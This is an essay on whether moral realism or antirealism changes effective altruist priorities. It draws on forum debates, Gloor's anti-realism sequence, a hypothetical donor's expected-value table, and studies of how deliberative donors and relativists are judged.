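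Chappell addressed the charge to Wildeford, but Bush's view is more austere. One commenter imagined a person whose goal is to eat every apple he sees but who refuses one, and suggested that surely he ought to have eaten it. Bush wouldn't accept even this without knowing what "ought" meant. He thinks there are facts about which means lead to which ends, but no reasons beyond those facts. If a nihilist is someone who thinks that no goal is worth pursuing independently of what anyone cares about, then Bush is one. He need not be indifferent between the racist and the anti-racist, because he can prefer one by his own values.

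This leaves out doubt about those values. Chappell says he wonders both what meets his standards and whether they are the right ones. For example, someone might know what every theory of wellbeing implies about a machine that gives people perfect simulated experiences, and still wonder whether plugging in would be good for her. Wildeford would rephrase this as a question about what she would endorse on reflection. That covers much of what people wonder about, but she might also wonder whether her reflective self would be wrong. Chappell thinks this is a real question even if nobody can answer it. Wildeford asked "Really warranted by what?", and Bush has the same difficulty with much of what realists say.

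### Trivial, false or unintelligible

Bush's general objection is that every version of moral realism is trivial, false or unintelligible. He directs the charge of unintelligibility mainly at non-naturalists, who believe in reasons that apply to people regardless of what they want, and in a kind of "should" that we can't explain in other terms. Bush suspects that these ideas may not mean anything, and says that their defenders can't give a satisfactory account of them.

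Bush usually objects that moral naturalism is trivial. If a naturalist says that moral facts are facts about what increases or decreases wellbeing, Bush replies that he already believed in those facts and has only learned a new label for them. He can't see what practical difference the label makes. As an extreme case, he could define "God" as a particular chair, point to the chair and announce that God exists. He has the same reaction to Oliver Scott Curry's theory that morality is about cooperation within groups. Even if Curry is right, Bush doesn't see what he is supposed to do with the information.

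David Mathers challenged him on this in the comments on *Debate*. "Red things are red" is trivial, he said, but he is well over 99% sure that it is true, so the triviality of naturalism is no evidence that it is false. He also doubted that naturalists were just choosing definitions, because some of them argue that moral properties are identical with complex social properties without saying which ones.

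Bush agreed that a trivial claim can be true, and said he didn't necessarily insist that naturalism was false. He didn't think naturalists were literally making up definitions, but he thought their theories might still amount to relabelling. When a naturalist claims to have discovered which natural facts are the moral ones, Bush may object instead that the theory doesn't fit the evidence.

Mathers then said that some respected philosophers think much of mathematics is true by virtue of meaning, yet nobody would call it trivial in the sense of not being worth bothering with. Bush replied that mathematics is worth bothering with because many things would be hard to do without it, but he couldn't see what difference it would make if the naturalist's moral facts didn't exist. If people designed a moral system to serve some purpose, as he thinks they did with mathematics, he might not call it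 trivial, but he would be an antirealist about it.

This answers the point about mathematics, at least for someone who shares Bush's view that mathematics is a useful human construction. But Mathers had also asked how Bush could be more than 99% confident in antirealism if some forms of naturalism might be true but trivial, and Bush didn't answer that directly. By his own definition, facts about what increases wellbeing could be enough to make moral realism true, even if calling them moral is trivial. He did say that, as a pragmatist, he thinks a theory's triviality can count towards its being false, but that he tries not to impose that view on other people. Without that view, his confidence makes sense only as confidence that no reasons or values have authority over people regardless of what they care about, which he told Mathers was his real concern. He added that most naturalists had thought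 about their positions much more than he had and would probably correct some of what he said about them.

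## Whether antirealism changes effective altruist priorities

In the comments on *Debate*, Bush said that nothing follows logically from antirealism by itself about how anyone should act. An antirealist can give away half her income or none of it without contradicting her antirealism.

Bush also said antirealism hasn't changed what he cares about. When a commenter called Rabbitball argued that if morality is subjective, nothing favours peace over war except what we think, Bush replied, "What we think is good enough." He said nobody needs the universe's approval to oppose hate, and he doubted that he cared any less than a realist about anything of practical significance.

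Rabbitball then brought up Fred, who prefers war, and argued that if Bush's opinion is good enough, so is Fred's, and a government can't follow both. Bush replied that for a relativist the two opinions don't contradict each other. That doesn't help with what Rabbitball mainly wanted to know by then, which was who should decide. Realism doesn't help much either, because even if there is a stance-independent fact about whether to go to war, ministers who disagree about it still need a way to choose, such as a vote.

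### Caring about the moral facts

Bush thinks he can manage without objective goods, and he told Chappell that he wouldn't care about them if they existed. Elsewhere in the thread, he said he has no desire to do whatever is stance-independently moral, though he admitted he might be wrong about how he would react. Another antirealist imagined an oracle announcing that torturing babies is good, while everything else he knew and felt stayed the same. This antirealist said he wouldn't change his moral views, and he couldn't see how facts he would ignore could have authority over him.

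Bentham's Bulldog replied to the oracle example with links to a post by Chappell and to one of his own, "Contra Bush on moral fetishism". Philosophers use "moral fetishism" to mean caring about doing the right thing as such, rather than about whatever makes it right. If you visit a friend in hospital only because visiting is right, your friend may reasonably feel that something is missing. A realist can use this idea to argue that Bush's indifference to a report on the moral facts proves little. Good people refrain from torturing babies because they care about babies, and they don't need such a report first.

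This is a fair reply, but it also supports Bush on the practical question. If a realist buys bednets because she cares about the children they protect, she will probably keep buying them if she stops believing in realism. The people most likely to change are those who started caring about strangers because they thought they had discovered that strangers matter.

### Persuasion without realism

The longest argument about practical consequences was with Arepo, a forum user who thinks that neither realism nor antirealism is well defined. Arepo called antirealism "a doctrine of conflict". Arepo argued that if reasoning can't change what people ultimately want, only threats, emotional manipulation, misinformation and violence can change their behaviour.

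Arepo gave the example of Bush trying to win his vote for a political candidate. Bush could threaten him, mislead him, play on his emotions or pretend to share his moral views. Bush could also honestly show Arepo that the candidate would benefit him, but Arepo thought this would rarely work, because people usually know their own interests best. The two other honest methods are to show that the candidate's policies fit a moral view they share, or to persuade Arepo of the correct moral view and show that the policies fit that. Arepo claimed that antirealists can't use either of these two methods.

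Bush answered that antirealists can appeal to shared views, as his two hypothetical utilitarians would. Two cultural relativists from the same culture can likewise argue about which policy fits its standards. He agreed that an antirealist can't sincerely appeal to stance-independent facts, but he thought this was no great loss. A realist who convinces someone of a moral fact still needs that person to care about it. To be sure of that, the realist has to assume motivational internalism, the view that recognising a moral truth in itself motivates a person, at least somewhat, to act on it.

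He also pointed out that we appeal to other people's values all the time. For example, a shopkeeper facing an armed robber can mention the security cameras and say that the police are on their way. This example is unfortunate because it resembles the kind of threat that Arepo said antirealists would have to rely on. The example of the two utilitarians is better. Effective altruists also often appeal to people's values, by asking someone who would help an injured child nearby why a child abroad should be different.

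Arepo conceded that very little persuasion uses either of the disputed methods, and that many antirealists would hate to manipulate anyone. But Arepo worried that people with fewer honest methods have more reason to use dishonest ones. Bush called this an open empirical question and predicted that realists are, if anything, more likely to threaten or manipulate others into obeying what they take to be the moral facts. Neither had evidence. Bush added that even if Arepo were right, that wouldn't make realism true.

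They also disagreed about whether an antirealist can care about things he will never experience. Arepo imagined someone who wants people to wear black ties at his funeral. He thought an antirealist who says he values this can only mean that he enjoys imagining it, so it shouldn't matter to him whether it happens. Bush replied that he wants his daughter to have a happy life long after he is dead, and that he would sacrifice his own welfare for it. He would do this because he values things besides his own experiences, not for the satisfaction of knowing he had made the sacrifice.

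Arepo answered that Bush has access only to his beliefs about the outcome, so the feelings that come with those beliefs must drive him. But what causes a desire is different from what the desire is for. If a father cared only about his own feelings, he would gladly take a pill that made him believe, falsely, that his daughter would thrive. Most fathers would refuse it, and they don't need moral realism to explain why. The same is true of donors who care whether a child they will never meet survives.

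Chappell is a realist, but he thinks metaethics matters much less in practice than whether people are willing to make moral judgments and argue about them. He was complaining about antirealists online who respond to moral arguments by saying "that's just your opinion". Bush does make moral judgments and applies them to other people, but he told Arepo that he has no more need to defend a moral standard than to defend his favourite colour. The comparison is misleading if it suggests that argument can't affect our values. Someone who cares about dogs and is indifferent to pigs can notice a tension and change her mind, whereas nobody has to reconcile liking blue with liking green. An antirealist can accept that without believing that anything beyond her own values determines how to resolve the tension.

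### Gloor's case that the question matters

Gloor (2022), in *Moral Anti-Realism*, argues that metaethics can affect what effective altruists do. He is also an antirealist. The essay introduces a series of nine posts, which he wrote partly because he thinks some effective altruists reason about morality in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection.

Gloor's slogan is that morality is "real" but under-defined. He thinks some moral questions have several defensible answers, though not every answer is defensible. Which one people reach depends, in his view, on what interests them and which considerations they emphasise. The idea of doing good impartially is under-defined in this way. Two well-informed people could both try to do this and disagree about whether creating a happy person is as good as making an existing person happy, without either necessarily being mistaken.

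Bush worries that people who wrongly believe in realism will "bite the bullet", accepting conclusions they would otherwise reject. For example, a simple theory might imply that we should let one person suffer terribly to spare a huge number of people a mild headache. A realist may accept this because she thinks the theory is probably true and her discomfort is a bias. An antirealist can instead ask whether she wants to live by a theory with that implication. But she risks also rejecting conclusions that are merely inconvenient, such as that she should give more. Her own values can still give her reason not to, if she is honest about what they are.

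Gloor also thinks realism can make people too passive, because people who expect to find a correct answer may put off forming their own convictions. This is compatible with Bush's claim that antirealism implies nothing about what to do, since Gloor is describing how believing in realism affects people's reasoning.

Some people who suspect that moral realism is false wager on it anyway, acting as if it is true because they think nothing would matter much otherwise. Gloor replies that the things we care about would still matter to us. He thinks a wager on irreducible reasons, which we can't explain in other terms, works only for people who are already deeply committed to having them, and that a wager on naturalism makes sense only for people who haven't yet formed moral convictions. By this reasoning, neither wager would work for Bush, who has moral convictions and says he wouldn't care about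 irreducible reasons if they existed.

### A donor with $10,000

Suppose a donor has $10,000 to divide between a charity that distributes bednets and one that gets hens out of cages. To use invented numbers, $5,000 spent on nets saves one child's life, and each dollar spent on hens spares one hen a year in a cage. The full $10,000 would save two children or spare 10,000 hens a year in a cage. Such figures depend on facts like malaria rates and how farmers respond to campaigns, so they are the same whether or not moral realism is true. A realist and an antirealist who both want to save children should both prefer this bednet charity to one that needs $50,000 to save a child.

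To compare nets with hens, the donor has to decide how much a hen's suffering counts. She is 70% confident in a theory on which sparing 2,000 hen-years is as good as saving one child, and 30% confident in a theory on which only humans count. The table gives the value, in children's lives, of spending all $10,000 on each charity.

| | Nets | Hens |
|---|---|---|
| Hens count (70%) | 2 | 5 |
| Only humans count (30%) | 2 | 0 |
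| Average, weighted by confidence | 2 | 3.5 |

If she maximises expected value, she gives everything to the hens, and would do so at any confidence in the first theory above 40%. But in the table, saving a child is equally important on both theories. If it is four times as important on the humans-only theory, nets score 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8, and she should give everything to nets. A realist may think there is a correct way to compare the theories, whereas an antirealist has to choose one that fits her values.

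The two views also differ over what her 70% means. For a realist, it is the probability that the first theory is true, like the probability that a drug works. On the forum, Chappell asked Peter Wildeford whether someone who has already settled on a moral theory should hedge in case she is wrong, and suggested that the question makes no sense on Wildeford's view. Wildeford said she could hedge if she had a further standard, such as maximising expected moral value across the theories she finds plausible. That would give her a way to hedge, but it doesn't explain what she might be wrong about.

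Gloor suggests that she might be wrong about her idealised values, meaning what she would value if she were perfectly wise and informed. In that case the 70% is a forecast of where careful reflection would lead her. But she could reflect in many ways. She might end up caring about hens if she started by visiting farms but not if she started by reading moral philosophy. Gloor says that setting up such a process takes many judgment calls and that, without a true morality to aim at, it has no obvious stopping point.

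Alternatively, her values may be unsettled, and the 70% may describe how strongly she feels pulled each way. If so, there is nothing for her to be right or wrong about yet, and the argument for maximising expected value is weaker. She could reasonably give $7,000 to the hens and $3,000 to nets because she cares about both.

This affects how much she should pay for moral research. If she could learn which theory was correct before giving, she would have a 70% chance of choosing hens and getting 5, and a 30% chance of choosing nets and getting 2. That averages 4.1, compared with 3.5 if she gives now, so on the table's assumptions she could justify spending up to about $1,460 of her $10,000 to find out. An antirealist who treats the 70% as a forecast can make the same calculation, provided she could learn from the research what she would come to value. If her values are unsettled, there is no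 answer yet for research to uncover, though it may help her form one.

It also affects whose conclusions she should trust. Suppose most moral philosophers in 2060 agree that hens don't matter. Gloor thinks a realist should probably move towards the views of well-informed, careful reasoners like these, but an antirealist should do so only if they also share her most fundamental intuitions, meaning those she is confident she would never give up unless she had to. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who doubts that there is anything metaphysically deep about morality, said on the forum that if his near-future self sent him a conclusion reached after thinking hard about an issue, he would be inclined to defer to it. That makes sense for an antirealist, because his near-future self probably shares most of his values, while the philosophers of 2060 may not.

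Gloor goes further and argues that confidence in realism doesn't fit well with moral uncertainty. In his view, the main way to become confident in a kind of realism that matters for effective altruists is to become confident in a particular moral theory. So a donor who is only 70% confident in her theory should also doubt that there is a single correct one. Bentham's Bulldog could answer that he is sure torture is objectively wrong without being sure of any complete theory. This is a good defense of realism, but it doesn't help the donor much, because she needs to know about hens and almost everyone already agrees about torture.

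Some people hope that AI will make moral discoveries for us, and that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would then act on them. Joseph Chu, a realist in the forum debate, thinks this confuses realism with motivational internalism, which he finds much less clearly true. He added that a superintelligence might not work out the moral truths at all. Daniel Friedrich, another realist, found this kind of optimism more attractive before he thought about what "should" means. To a human, "I should do this" tends to suggest "I want to do this", but he now takes it to mean only that the action is best if one wants to create the most value impartially. A machine could know that an action is best in this sense and still want something else. Even if internalism is true, a machine's other goals might move it more strongly than morality does.

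### How people judge careful donors and relativists

Even if antirealism implies nothing about how to act, believing it might still affect people's behaviour. According to *Exploring Metaethical Commitments*, Young and Durwin found in 2013 that people were more likely to give to charity after being prompted to think of morality in more objective terms. Many priming experiments of this kind have failed to replicate, so the result is weak evidence. It also concerns whether people give, rather than whether they choose effective charities.

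Bush's research suggests that reputation affects that choice. *Does maximizing good make people look bad?* (Montealegre, Bush and colleagues, 2025) reports seven studies comparing "deliberators", who consider how cost-effective a charity is, with "empathizers", who respond to their feelings for the recipients. Participants saw deliberators as less moral and less desirable as social partners, and they accurately predicted this reaction. When the researchers drew attention to reputation, participants were more likely to choose less cost-effective causes that evoked more empathy.

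The donor with the table would face this problem whether or not she was a realist. In *Doing good effectively is unusual*, Chappell defends people like her by saying that donors who are guided by numbers may seem to be moved by the numbers themselves, but are really responding to the people the numbers represent. That may be true of her, but it won't help her reputation if other people can't see it.

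Professing relativism seems to have the opposite effect on a person's reputation, at least when no particular moral issue is involved. In the first of five studies in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025) showed 210 Americans a survey answer from a man called John. For 102 of them, John said that when people disagree about a moral issue, at most one answer can be correct. For the other 108, he said that each person can be correct according to their own moral standards. Those who saw the relativist answer rated John higher on seven-point scales for tolerance, empathy and moral character, and for how good a friend, neighbour or colleague he would make.

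The second study showed each participant both kinds of person and got similar results, but participants also thought the objectivist took morality more seriously. That could matter to a movement that asks people to make sacrifices. Bush and Moss had criticised researchers for using similar statements to find out what participants themselves believe. Moss and colleagues take the criticism seriously, but they think it matters less here because they were studying how people react to someone who makes such statements.

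In the third study, which used particular moral issues, the ratings depended on whether the person being rated agreed with the participant. Moss and colleagues suggest that we like tolerance in our opponents but may doubt the commitment of an ally who is tolerant of them. In the fourth study, participants' answers about whether morality is relative depended on whether they were trying to impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them. But in the fifth, telling participants that such a person would evaluate them had no effect. Either this didn't make them worry about their reputation, or reputation has less influence on what people say about morality than the other studies suggest.

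These results are about relativists who say that both sides can be right. People are unlikely to see an antirealist as especially tolerant if he condemns others by his own standards, as Bush does.
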